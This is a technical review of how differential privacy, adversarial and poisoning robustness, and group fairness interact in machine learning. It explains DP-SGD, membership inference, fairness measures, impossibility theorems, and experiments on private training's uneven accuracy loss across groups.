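# Conflicts between privacy, robustness and fairness in machine learning, and how to set joint requirements

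## What privacy, robustness and fairness mean, and how a conflict between them is measured

A machine-learning model is a program produced by a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs match a set of examples well. Developers usually judge the model by its accuracy, the share of new cases it gets right. The banks, hospitals and governments that use such models also care about privacy, robustness and fairness. Privacy concerns what an outsider can learn from the model about the people in its training data. Robustness concerns whether the model keeps working when its inputs or data are not what the developer expected. Fairness concerns whether it works equally well for different groups of people. *Trustworthy AI*, a survey of the field by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), treats these as separate dimensions that support one another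 in some cases and conflict in others.

Developers usually protect one property at a time. Each protective method, or defence, changes how the model learns, so it can also change the other properties. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK*, call this side effect an unintended interaction. A defence against one risk may raise or lower another risk. Exact measures of all three properties are needed to tell a real conflict from an accident of the experiment. The definitions that follow are the ones engineers use, and the law uses the same words in other senses.

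### Privacy

The standard definition is differential privacy (DP), which limits how much the output of an algorithm can depend on any one record. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, applied it to neural networks in this form. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

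Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

In machine learning, the output is the trained model. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the main bound fails. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records.

Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 means that one person's presence in the data can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, since e^1 ≈ 2.7. At ε = 8 the factor is about 2,981. A survey method from 1965 is an example with ε near 1. Each respondent flips a coin and, on heads, answers a sensitive question truthfully. On tails, they flip again, and the second flip determines the answer. The recorded answer is true three times in four, so a true answer is three times as likely as a false one, and ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*,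 points out that people trusted this method decades before anyone defined ε.

ε also limits how well an attacker who sees the model can tell whether a given record was in the training data. The attacker's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members they flag, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of outsiders they flag. Under (ε, δ)-DP, TPR is at most e^ε · FPR + δ (*That which we call private*, 2019), and also at most 1 − e^−ε(1 − FPR − δ). When δ = 0 and members and outsiders are equally common, at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1) of the records the attacker flags are members (Kulynych and Honkela, *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, 2026). This limit is 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

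On its own, then, ε = 8 guarantees almost no protection. Models trained with the usual private method are much better protected than that, because the method adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, while the general bound must also cover algorithms that protect far less. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) found in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that one number, μ, describes the method's protection almost perfectly. Attacking the model is as hard as telling whether a single draw came from a bell curve centred on 0 or from one centred on μ. They convert ε = 1 into μ = 0.27 and ε = 8 into μ = 1.67, both at δ = 10⁻⁵. The table compares the resulting limits on an attack with those that follow from ε and δ alone.

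| Outsiders flagged by mistake | Members found, ε = 1: from ε and δ alone | ε = 1: Gaussian noise | ε = 8: from ε and δ alone | ε = 8: Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.24% | 99.97% | 7.8% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 99.97% | 26% |
| 10% | 27% | 16% | 99.97% | 65% |

At ε = 1, an attacker does little better than guessing. At ε = 8, an attacker may identify a quarter of the training set's members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members, which is a real but partial exposure.

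Two models with the same ε need not be equally private. Gomez and colleagues show that a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ protects people better than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its 2020 redistricting data. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, found that the Bureau's original guarantee is as strong as pure DP with ε = 2.94 against an attacker who accepts 5% false positives. Protection also depends on the unit of privacy, which may be one photograph or everything one user ever uploaded. Protecting the whole user is a much stronger promise. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a guide by Google researchers, call ε ≤ 1 strong and ε ≤ 10 reasonable, but only where the unit is a whole user or each user contributes a single example.

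### Training with differential privacy

Ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction of parameter change that raises the model's error, or loss, fastest) and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. Abadi and colleagues set out the standard form of DP-SGD, which changes this step as follows.

1. Pick a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of entering it.
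2. Compute a separate gradient g for each example in the batch. Ordinary SGD needs only the average.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a threshold C, shrink it to length C, which means multiplying g by min(1, C/‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC, and divide by the batch size.
5. Move the parameters against this noisy average.
6. Account for the budget: a program called a privacy accountant tracks the loss of privacy over all steps and converts the total into ε at a chosen δ.

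The same clip-and-noise update appears in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). Clipping limits how much one person's data can change the model, and the noise hides the influence that remains. Clipping also shrinks the largest gradients the most, which is one reason private training can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others.

The choice of accountant can greatly change the reported ε for the same training run, even though the true privacy is the same. For a run of 10,000 steps with batches of 1% of the data and σ = 4, Abadi and colleagues' accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34. A comparison of two private models therefore has to use the same accounting for both.

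### Membership inference

Differential privacy puts an upper limit on how much a model can leak. Researchers measure how much a particular model actually leaks by attacking it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to choose either a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker receives the record, may query the model, and guesses whether the record came from the training set.

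In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses "member" when the model's loss on the record is low, because training lowers the loss on training records. Against an image classifier with 92% test accuracy, this attack guessed right 60% of the time, largely because it was good at recognising non-members, which does no harm. Among the 1% of records with the lowest loss, where a guess of "member" should be most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

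Average success can hide the opposite error too. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average success, but only the first exposes real people. They therefore proposed reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Recent work such as *LeakBoost* (2026) follows that convention, but earlier evidence often does not. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022), a review of conflicts between privacy and other goals, defines privacy risk as the average share of correct guesses, and the experiments it reproduces used simple threshold attacks.

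An attack also gives only a lower bound on how much a model leaks. Carlini and colleagues' method, which trains many comparison models with and without the target record, succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. A model that looked private in 2020 may have looked so only because the attacks were weak.

### Robustness

Researchers use "robustness" for three things. Adversarial robustness is resistance to inputs that someone has deliberately altered while the model is in use, such as a road sign marked so that a car's vision system misreads it. Robustness to distribution shift is resistance to differences between the training data and the data the model is used on, which can arise without an attacker. For example, a model trained on one hospital's scans may rely on cues that stop working on scans from another hospital's machines. Robustness to poisoning is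 resistance to corrupted training data, such as false examples that an attacker adds to a crowdsourced dataset.

Confusing different kinds of robustness leads to wrong conclusions about privacy. Strobel and Shokri note that resistance to poisoning fits well with differential privacy because both limit the influence of a few records. In the experiments they review, however, training for adversarial robustness increased membership leakage. We therefore can't test whether robustness conflicts with privacy without specifying which kind of robustness we mean.

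The main defence against altered inputs is adversarial training, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, formulated as a problem of minimising the worst case. Let θ be the model's parameters, x an input, y its correct label, L the loss, and R the set of allowed alterations r, for example all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. Training then looks for

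min over θ of E[ max over r in R of L(θ, x + r, y) ],

where E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack. In practice the algorithm starts from a point near x, takes several small steps that raise the loss, and after each step pulls the input back inside the allowed set. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered inputs that result. Researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test cases the model still gets right under attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against their strongest attacks.

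These figures are empirical, like the results of membership inference. The inner search finds strong alterations but cannot rule out a worse one, and only certified methods prove a limit on the worst case. Mądry and colleagues also found that robust networks need much more capacity than ordinary ones, so the defence may require a larger model, and model size affects how much a network memorises.

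### Fairness

Group fairness means that groups are equal on a chosen statistic, and the choice of statistic matters a great deal. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and the bank later learns who would have repaid.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, model approves | 48 | 24 |
| Would repay, model refuses | 12 | 6 |
| Would not repay, model approves | 8 | 21 |
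| Would not repay, model refuses | 32 | 49 |

Four common measures give four different verdicts on this model.

- The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served group. The model is right about 80 people in group A (48 + 32) and 73 in group B (24 + 49), a gap of 7 points.
- Demographic parity requires equal approval rates. The model approves 56% of group A and 45% of group B, a difference of 11 points.
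- Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among people who would repay. Here the rates are 48 of 60 and 24 of 30, both 80%, so the model meets it exactly.
- Equalised odds requires that and also equal approval rates among people who would not repay. Those rates are 8 of 40 (20%) and 21 of 70 (30%), so the model fails by 10 points.

Improving one fairness measure can worsen another. To match group A's approval rate, the bank would have to approve 11 more people in group B. Only 6 of the people it refused in that group would repay, so at least 5 of the new loans would go to people who would not, and the 30% would rise to at least 37%. A report that a defence "reduced fairness" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

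### When a conflict counts as documented

When several models are compared on several measures, a model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model does better on one measure without doing worse on another. Suppose an attacker can identify 5% of model A's training-set members, and A's accuracy gap between groups is 4 points. The figures are 2% and 7 points for model B, and 5% and 8 points for model C. A and B are on the frontier because each beats the other on one measure. C is not, because A is just as private and has half the gap. C's owner could therefore train a better model without trading privacy for fairness.

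A frontier drawn from experiments covers only the models that have been trained, and a better method can move it. An apparent conflict may therefore result from the method used rather than from the properties themselves. A conflict can reasonably be called documented if researchers applied a defence, another property got worse compared with a matched control, and the result held up under fair tuning, several metrics and repeated runs.

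A matched control has the same data, network and starting point as the defended model and differs only in the defence. Pretraining on public data can easily break this condition. Cyffers criticises studies that pretrain on one image collection and then train "privately" on another that overlaps with it, because the privacy accounting omits the overlapping images.

Many comparisons are weakest at tuning the ordinary and private models with equal care. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning (2025)*, a survey, reports that DP-SGD is highly sensitive to settings including the clipping threshold, the noise, the learning rate, the batch size and even the activation function. Ponomareva and colleagues add that larger batches and more steps can recover much of the lost accuracy at the same ε. If a researcher carefully tunes the ordinary model and then reuses its settings for the private one, the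 measured accuracy loss will include the effect of poor tuning as well as the effect of the defence.

The choice of metric can change which privacy attack ranks as stronger. In Carlini and colleagues' tests, one attack had 59.5% accuracy but failed completely at low false-positive rates, while another with only 53.5% accuracy did better at those rates. A defence that seems to raise leakage when measured by attack accuracy may lower it when measured by attack success at low false-positive rates, and vice versa.

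Repeated runs matter because training is random, especially with added noise. Small test groups add sampling error. If a test set holds 200 people from each of two groups and the model is right about 80% of them, the difference in accuracy between the groups has a standard error of 4 points from chance alone, so a gap that widens by 3 points in one run is weak evidence of a real change. More runs average out the randomness of training, but only more test data reduces the sampling error.

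### Conflict between properties, or a shared loss of accuracy

Most defences lower accuracy, which in turn lowers other measures. Ponomareva and colleagues report that the best private model trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, reached 32.4% accuracy at ε = 8, while the same network without privacy reached 76.8%. By late 2025, Cyffers cited 39.2% for private training. Robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy, because leaving an input unchanged is one of the allowed alterations. The private model that reached 32.4% would therefore score no higher under attack, even if DP-SGD had no separate effect on robustness. A researcher needs a non-private model with the same ordinary accuracy as a second control to isolate a conflict between privacy and robustness.

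The same care applies to fairness. Suppose a model is 90% accurate for one group and 80% for another. If private training lowers these figures to 80% and 70%, both groups lose accuracy but the gap between them is unchanged. If it lowers them to 85% and 65%, the gap doubles, so private training has worsened fairness as well as accuracy. The gap can also shrink because the model has become inaccurate for both groups.

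More data often removes the shared loss. In 2022 results that Gomez and colleagues reproduce, a private CIFAR-10 model at ε = 1 reached 56.8% accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 94.7% after pretraining on ImageNet. Cyffers's objection about overlapping data applies to this kind of pairing, so the second figure may overstate how well private training works.

Privacy, robustness and fairness are trivial to satisfy together unless the model must also reach some minimum accuracy. A loan model that approves everyone ignores its training data, so its ε is 0. No altered input changes its decision, and it satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds perfectly. But in the example above it would be right about 60 people in group A and 30 in group B, which is too inaccurate for a bank to use.

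## What has been proved about whether the properties can be had together

An impossibility theorem covers every algorithm of a given kind, including those nobody has invented yet, which an experiment cannot do. But it applies only when its assumptions hold, and several of the theorems below rest on assumptions that are false for the systems banks and hospitals run.

### Exact fairness under pure differential privacy

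Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, showed that pure differential privacy, where δ = 0, can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups, even when the learner knows the whole population instead of a sample. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, later found a gap in the proof, because the classifier that was supposed to violate equal opportunity satisfied it. Agarwal then proved a stronger theorem in a different way. If a learning algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy for some finite ε and guarantees that every classifier it outputs is at least approximately fair, it can output only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer.

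For a lender, the proof runs as follows.

1. Take a classifier h that the algorithm outputs with some positive probability on a dataset D. Change one record to get D′. Privacy requires Pr[M(D) = h] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) = h]. The left side is above zero, so the right side is too, and h is also a possible output on D′.
2. Keep changing records one at a time. Enough changes turn any dataset into any other, so h is a possible output on every dataset.
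3. The algorithm guarantees that its outputs are fair, so h must be fair on every dataset.
4. Suppose h is not constant. Then it refuses some applicant profile in one group and approves some profile in the other. Build a dataset from these two profiles alone, in which nearly all the refused people would repay and nearly all the approved people would not. The approval rate is 0% in one group and 100% in the other, and the same is true among people who would repay. So h is unfair on this dataset, which contradicts step 3.

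This argument works for any finite ε, whether 0.1 or 1,000, because it uses only the fact that a positive probability cannot fall to zero when the dataset changes. The probability can still become negligible. At ε = 1, an algorithm that is certain to output a classifier on one dataset may output it with a probability as low as e^−100, about 4 × 10^−44, on a dataset that differs in 100 records. An unfair classifier may therefore be possible in theory but never appear in practice.

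Cummings and colleagues proved that privacy and fairness are compatible if the algorithm only has to be approximately fair with high probability, and they gave an efficient private algorithm that does this with useful accuracy. Agarwal's theorem still applies if the approximate fairness guarantee must cover every output. The proof also fails when δ > 0, because step 1 then has "+ δ" on its right-hand side and h can have probability zero on D′. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2019), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues built private algorithms for equalised odds. These algorithms have δ > 0, so they do not contradict the theorem, as *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* (2021) points out.

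According to *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021), on some populations the only classifiers that satisfy exact equal opportunity have trivial accuracy, even without a privacy requirement.

Few real systems meet the assumptions of the impossibility theorem. DP-SGD has δ > 0 because it adds Gaussian noise, and lenders don't promise fair results on every possible population.

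### Rare groups in long-tailed data

Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, found a conflict that arises because a private model cannot learn much from a few records. It does not depend on δ being zero or on improbable outputs.

Suppose a subpopulation has k records in the training data, all with the same label. The label was equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and nothing else in the data indicates which it is. Switching the label changes k records, so with δ = 0 the probability that the model answers "yes" can change by a factor of at most e^(kε). Averaged over the two possible labels, the model is therefore right about this subpopulation at most e^(kε)/(e^(kε) + 1) of the time. This is the previous section's limit on a membership attack, with kε in place of ε.

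| Records of the subpopulation | Highest possible accuracy, ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 99.97% |
| 6 | 65% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 50 | 99.3% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Sanyal and colleagues apply this kind of limit to a population with a few common subpopulations and a long tail of rare ones. The number of rare subpopulations grows in proportion to the dataset, so each stays rare however much data the developer collects. Unfairness here is the accuracy discrepancy, which is the error on the rare subpopulations minus the overall error. A model can have a large discrepancy and a low overall error. For example, if rare subpopulations make up 4% of people and the model is wrong about 55% of them and right about everyone else, its overall error is 2.2%.

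For ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, their first theorem describes populations where a private learner has an overall error of at most 2.5% and a discrepancy of at least 50 points. It assumes that the learner makes no mistakes on any subpopulation that appears more than once in the data. No private learner can literally satisfy this assumption when both labels are possible. At ε = 1.11 and δ = 0.01, the highest possible accuracy on a subpopulation with two records is about 91%. A more general theorem does not require perfect accuracy, but its lower bound on the discrepancy is smaller, at most 17 points when two labels are equally likely.

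The paper also gives a simple algorithm as an illustration. It flips each training label with probability 47.5%, which gives ε = 0.1, and then assigns each subpopulation the majority label among its records. With 100,000 records and 100,000 rare subpopulations that together make up 20% of the population, almost every subpopulation has either more than 6,000 records, where the error is at most 5%, or fewer than five, where it is at least 35%.

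Privacy causes only part of that difference. About 82% of the rare subpopulations have no record in the data, so even an ordinary learner can only guess about them. Its error on the rare subpopulations would be about 41%, compared with about 50% for the private algorithm. The noise therefore raises error by about 9 percentage points on the rare subpopulations and by almost nothing on the common ones.

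A third theorem covers extremely strict privacy, where ε shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of records. The discrepancy then falls because the model also fails on the common subpopulations.

Real data often do have a long tail. Sanyal and colleagues divided CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes each, by every combination of attributes, and many combinations occurred only once. The assumption that each subpopulation's label is unrelated to the others' is much less realistic, because a face classifier learns about a rare combination of features from similar, more common ones. They also divided CelebA by two different sets of 11 attributes. The subpopulations had nearly the same range of sizes in both divisions, but private training badly hurt the small ones in only one division, so a subpopulation's size alone does not predict whether private training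 will hurt it.

The theorem also mainly constrains models with very small ε. Its general form covers subpopulations with fewer than about 0.69/ε records, which means at most six records at ε = 0.1 and less than one at ε = 1. Many developers train at ε between 1 and 10, where the theorem hardly restricts accuracy.

### A cost that shrinks as the data grow

By contrast, *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on how much a private model can differ, on a fairness measure, from the best non-private model of the same type trained on the same data.

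The proof has two parts. The first shows that models with similar parameters have similar fairness. A small change to a model can alter only the decisions that were close to call, so the effect depends on the margin, which is the model's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other. The second part shows that the private model's parameters are close to the ordinary model's, because the noise that privacy requires shrinks as the dataset grows. Together they give, with high probability,

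difference in fairness ≤ χ · K · √p / (n · ε),

where n is the number of records and p the number of parameters. χ is large when many people in the relevant groups have small margins, and K collects the constants of the training problem. Twice as many records halve the bound, apart from slowly growing logarithms. The bound covers demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalised odds and equal accuracy.

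The bound on how much privacy can change fairness was calculated at ε = 1 for logistic regression, a simple model that weighs each feature and adds up the results. With 182,339 CelebA records, privacy could change demographic parity by at most 9.75 points and equal opportunity by at most 10.4. With about 1.5 million records from folktables, a collection of US census survey data, the limits were 0.26 and 0.17 points. The fairness of 100 randomly drawn private models also moved towards that of the non-private model as the data grew. Below about 100,000 records, the bound was too loose to be useful at ε = 1.

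This result differs from Sanyal and colleagues' largely because the data grow differently. In Sanyal and colleagues' long-tailed setting, new records keep bringing new rare subpopulations, so the number of records for each one never rises. Mangold and colleagues keep the population and the model fixed while records accumulate. A lender with a simple scoring model, a few large groups and a million customers is closer to this second setting, while a hospital that wants to diagnose hundreds of rare conditions is closer to the long-tailed one.

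The guarantee is also relative to the ordinary model, so if that model is very unfair, the private one may be equally unfair and still satisfy the bound. The proof assumes that the training problem is strongly convex, meaning that the loss has a single lowest point and curves upwards in every direction from it. Logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights meets this condition, but deep neural networks do not. The link between similar parameters and similar fairness holds for networks too, but nobody has a tight bound on how far private training moves a network's parameters. Margins also help to explain why some fair models are fragile under attack.

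### What DP-SGD does inside a small network

Neither result explains the accuracy gaps measured in neural networks trained with DP-SGD at moderate ε. Xu and Chen (2026) studied DP-SGD directly in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*. Their network has one trained layer of filters and a fixed output layer. Each input has two patches, one carrying a feature that identifies the class and the other containing random noise. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, so the data contain four groups.

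The proved upper bound on each group's loss has three parts. The first disappears with training, the second shrinks with more data, and the third comes from privacy and is proportional to 1/(Λ · γ · F). The privacy part grows when any of these three factors gets smaller, so each is a separate source of harm.

- F is the strength of the group's feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. The noise hides weak features more easily.
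- Λ measures how much of the group's gradient survives clipping. Groups with larger gradients lose more of the signal they would have contributed.
- γ is the group's share of the training data. A smaller group has less signal to set against the same noise.

These sources can have opposite effects. In Xu and Chen's synthetic data, the best-placed group has a feature eight times as strong as the worst-placed group's (4 against 0.5) and four times as many records (44% against 11%). But its stronger feature also produces larger gradients, so clipping harms it 2.4 times as much. Overall, the privacy term is about 13 times larger for the worst-placed group. Xu and Chen also proved a lower bound on the average loss, and this bound rises as F falls, so the harm from weak features does not merely reflect a loose upper bound. In their experiments on these data, the differences in loss between groups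 widened as the noise increased.

Longer training can make matters worse. At a fixed privacy budget, the noise variance must grow in proportion to the number of steps T, so the privacy term grows roughly as √T. Pretraining on public data can reduce the number of private steps, but Xu and Chen proved that the benefit shrinks as the public and private data become less alike. In the worst case, pretraining is worse than starting from scratch. When they rotated the private CIFAR-10 images by 67.5 degrees, a pretrained network's accuracy fell from 91% to 37%.

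When an attacker deliberately alters the inputs, the paper's upper bound on the loss gains an extra term, one part of which grows in proportion to √T times the privacy noise. The noise accumulates in the network's weights, and larger weights turn a small change in the input into a larger change in the output. This is evidence of a mechanism by which privacy could reduce robustness, but it does not prove that private networks are less robust, because a higher upper bound does not imply a higher loss. Xu and Chen's experiments on synthetic data supported the mechanism for only some groups. They also padded real images so that the object took up less of the picture. With the most padding, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 97% to 86%, and accuracy under attack fell from 95% to 1%. All the networks in that comparison were private, so it shows how much weak features matter but not the separate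 effect of privacy.

This analysis is more relevant than one of an abstract learner because it studies DP-SGD, the method real systems use. Its other assumptions are further from practice: two classes, features that do not overlap, privacy noise weaker than the features, and batches that hold a fixed share of the dataset. Xu and Chen also cite a 2026 analysis by Shi and colleagues, in which privacy noise can improve how well a two-layer network generalises when the inputs have very many dimensions.

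### Building the fairness limit into private training

If much of the harm comes from the training method, a different method might avoid it. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Cebere and colleagues, 2025) presents one called RaCO-DP. Developers set a limit on the difference between groups, for example that approval rates may differ by at most 5 percentage points, and the algorithm trains the model towards meeting it. Such limits are called rate constraints because they apply to how often the model gives a certain answer in each group.

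Ordinary DP-SGD cannot handle these constraints directly because it clips each person's gradient separately, while an approval rate depends on everyone in the group. RaCO-DP solves this in three steps in each training round.

1. It counts the model's predictions in the current batch by group and answer, and adds noise to the counts. Each person belongs to one group and contributes a total of 1, so a small amount of noise is enough.
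2. It uses the noisy counts to work out how each person's record affects the constraint, adds this to that person's ordinary gradient, and then clips and adds noise as DP-SGD does.
3. It raises the penalty for any constraint that the noisy counts show to be broken. This costs no extra privacy, because the counts are already private.

The algorithm is provably private and provably converges to an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the parameters bring little further improvement. The error depends on the size of the smallest group, so rare groups remain difficult. One term in the error shrinks so slowly that halving it takes 16 times as much data. The convergence proof assumes a smooth loss and no clipping, but developers clip in practice. It also does not guarantee that the final model meets the constraint.

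In experiments, however, at ε = 1 and with a 10-point difference in approval-type rates, a network of 6.4 million parameters reached 90% accuracy on CelebA, compared with 95% for a non-private model. Logistic regression came close to its non-private accuracy on several tables of personal data. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that conflicts between privacy and fairness may be smaller than researchers have believed, and that a well-designed algorithm can overcome them.

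The paper's evidence supports that view for demographic parity and equalised odds when groups are reasonably large. The long-tail problem remains, because a model can approve two groups at equal rates and still be much less accurate for one of them. The paper also accepts the older impossibility result and allows a small difference between groups, because exact equality is generally out of reach under differential privacy. Clipping was also an obstacle, since even with no noise added, the algorithm could not meet a required false-negative rate of zero (no missed positive cases) when the clipping threshold was below 12.5.

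### Turning robust estimators into private ones, and back

Theorems show that privacy and robustness to corrupted training data can be achieved together. A robust estimator stays accurate when someone corrupts part of the data. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) and *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) independently give the same general method for turning such an estimator into a private one.

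The method scores each possible answer by the smallest number of records someone would have to change to make the robust estimator produce it. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score/2) in Asi and colleagues' version. The choice is private because changing one record changes any score by at most 1.

For example, the method can be used to estimate the median salary of 10,001 people. Moving the median to the salary 20 places higher takes 20 changed records, so at ε = 1 the method is about 22,000 times less likely to return that salary than the true median. It therefore nearly always returns a salary close to the true median. It would fail with the mean, because one extreme record can move the mean anywhere, so almost every wrong answer would have a score of 1.

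Asi and colleagues proved that the private estimate has at most four times the error of the robust one, provided that the robust estimator can withstand corruption of a share of the records equal to

2 · (d · ln(R/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β)) / (n · ε).

Here d is how many numbers the estimator produces, R limits how large the answer can be, α₀ is the required precision, and β is the allowed chance of failure. With 10,000 records, ε = 1, R/α₀ = 1,000 and β = 1%, an estimator that produces one number must tolerate about 23 corrupted records. An estimator that produces 100 numbers must tolerate about 1,390, or 14% of the data. For 1,000 numbers, the requirement exceeds the size of the dataset.

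The other direction, from privacy to robustness, is simpler. If a private algorithm fails with probability β, changing k records can raise that probability to at most β · e^(kε). An algorithm that fails one time in a million at ε = 1 will fail at most 2.2% of the time after an attacker changes 10 records. At ε = 8, the bound allows a single changed record to multiply the failure probability by 2,981, so weak privacy guarantees almost no protection against corruption.

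For estimates of a single number, Asi and colleagues proved that the best possible private error matches, up to constant factors, the best possible error when a share of about log(n)/(nε) of the data is corrupted. When d numbers are estimated, the match loosens by a factor of about d. Hopkins and colleagues also found cases where the general method uses more data than necessary, such as when error is measured by the worst single coordinate.

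Both papers assume that the uncorrupted records are independent draws from the same distribution, and pure differential privacy also requires a known limit on the size of the answer. The general method is usually too slow to run, because computing a score means searching through possible datasets. For Gaussian data, Hopkins and colleagues developed efficient algorithms that are both private and robust. To estimate the mean and covariance of d variables, these need a number of records that grows roughly as d², while earlier efficient methods with both properties needed about d^3.5. For 100 variables, that is ten thousand records instead of ten million, ignoring constant factors. A statistics office that publishes averages can come close to meeting these assumptions, but a developer training a network with millions of parameters cannot.

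These theorems concern corrupted training data, so they do not contradict the experiments that Strobel and Shokri review, in which adversarial training increased membership leakage. A model whose parameters were fixed before any data was collected has ε = 0, but changing one pixel may still flip its answer.

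## Experiments on privacy and fairness

The theorems hardly restrict fairness at ε between 1 and 10, so only experiments can show how much accuracy each group loses under private training in that range. *Holistic Survey of Privacy and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Shaham, Hajisafi and colleagues, 2023) reports that some studies found privacy and fairness in conflict and others found them in harmony. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers tuned their models, which fairness measure they used and how rare the disadvantaged group was.

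### The first measurements

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) reported in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that DP-SGD reduces accuracy more for some groups than for others. Researchers now call this effect the disparate impact of DP, which is distinct from the legal doctrine of the same name. The experiments compared models trained with and without DP-SGD on data in which some groups were much smaller than others.

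| Task | Training data | ε | Effect of private training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face photograph | 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces | target below 10 | Accuracy fell more for darker-skinned faces |
| Age from a face photograph | 60,000 faces, tested on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin colour | target below 10 | The groups the ordinary model served worst lost the most |
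| Sentiment of a tweet | 60,000 tweets in Standard American English, 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Almost no loss on Standard American English, a large loss on African-American English |
| Type of plant or animal | 60,000 photographs, from 20,574 birds down to 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 | Small loss on common classes, large loss on rare ones |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 500 images of the digit 8, about 6,000 of each other digit | 6.23 | Accuracy on 8s fell from 97% to 77%, and on 2s from 99% to 98% |

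In the digits test, the gap between 8s and 2s grew from 2 points to 21. It was at least 20 points at every privacy budget tested, all of which had ε below 10.

Some of the other tests are weaker evidence. The private tweet classifier still performed worse than the ordinary one after two days of training, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed their sentiment and dialect. Private training on the plant and animal photographs took about four days, compared with eight hours for ordinary training, so they ran it in full with only one group of settings. Rarity did not fully explain the results, since both models did well on reptiles, a relatively rare class.

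### How clipping and noise affect a small group

In the digits experiment, the clipping limit was 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8. About 0.9% of the images were 8s, so a batch of 256 held two or three of them. Suppose a batch holds two, and the network still handles 8s badly, so each has a gradient of length 4. Each of the other 254 images has a gradient of length 0.8. Clipping shrinks each 8's gradient to length 1, a quarter of its original length, but leaves the other gradients unchanged because they are already below the limit. If the gradients within each group all point the same way, clipping reduces the total length for the 8s from 8 to 2, while the total for the other images stays at 203.2.

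| | Two 8s | 254 other images |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull before clipping | 8 | 203 |
| Total pull after clipping | 2 | 203 |
| Noise in any one direction (standard deviation) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pull after clipping, divided by noise | 2.5 | 254 |

The same noise therefore matters about a hundred times more for the 8s. Raising the clipping limit does not help them, because DP-SGD scales the noise with the limit. With a limit of 4, the 8s keep their full pull of 8, but the noise rises to 3.2, so the ratio of pull to noise is still 2.5. At any limit, this ratio can't exceed the number of the group's examples in the batch divided by the noise multiplier, here 2/0.8. Larger batches include more 8s, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that they narrowed the gap but increased ε.

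In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's private network, the average length of the gradient for 8s fell from 170 to only 110 after 60 passes through the data, while for the common digits it fell from 23 to 11. Accuracy on 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone, but 77% with both. They suggest that large gradients can outweigh the noise if they aren't clipped, and that the network can still learn slowly from clipped gradients if no noise hides them.

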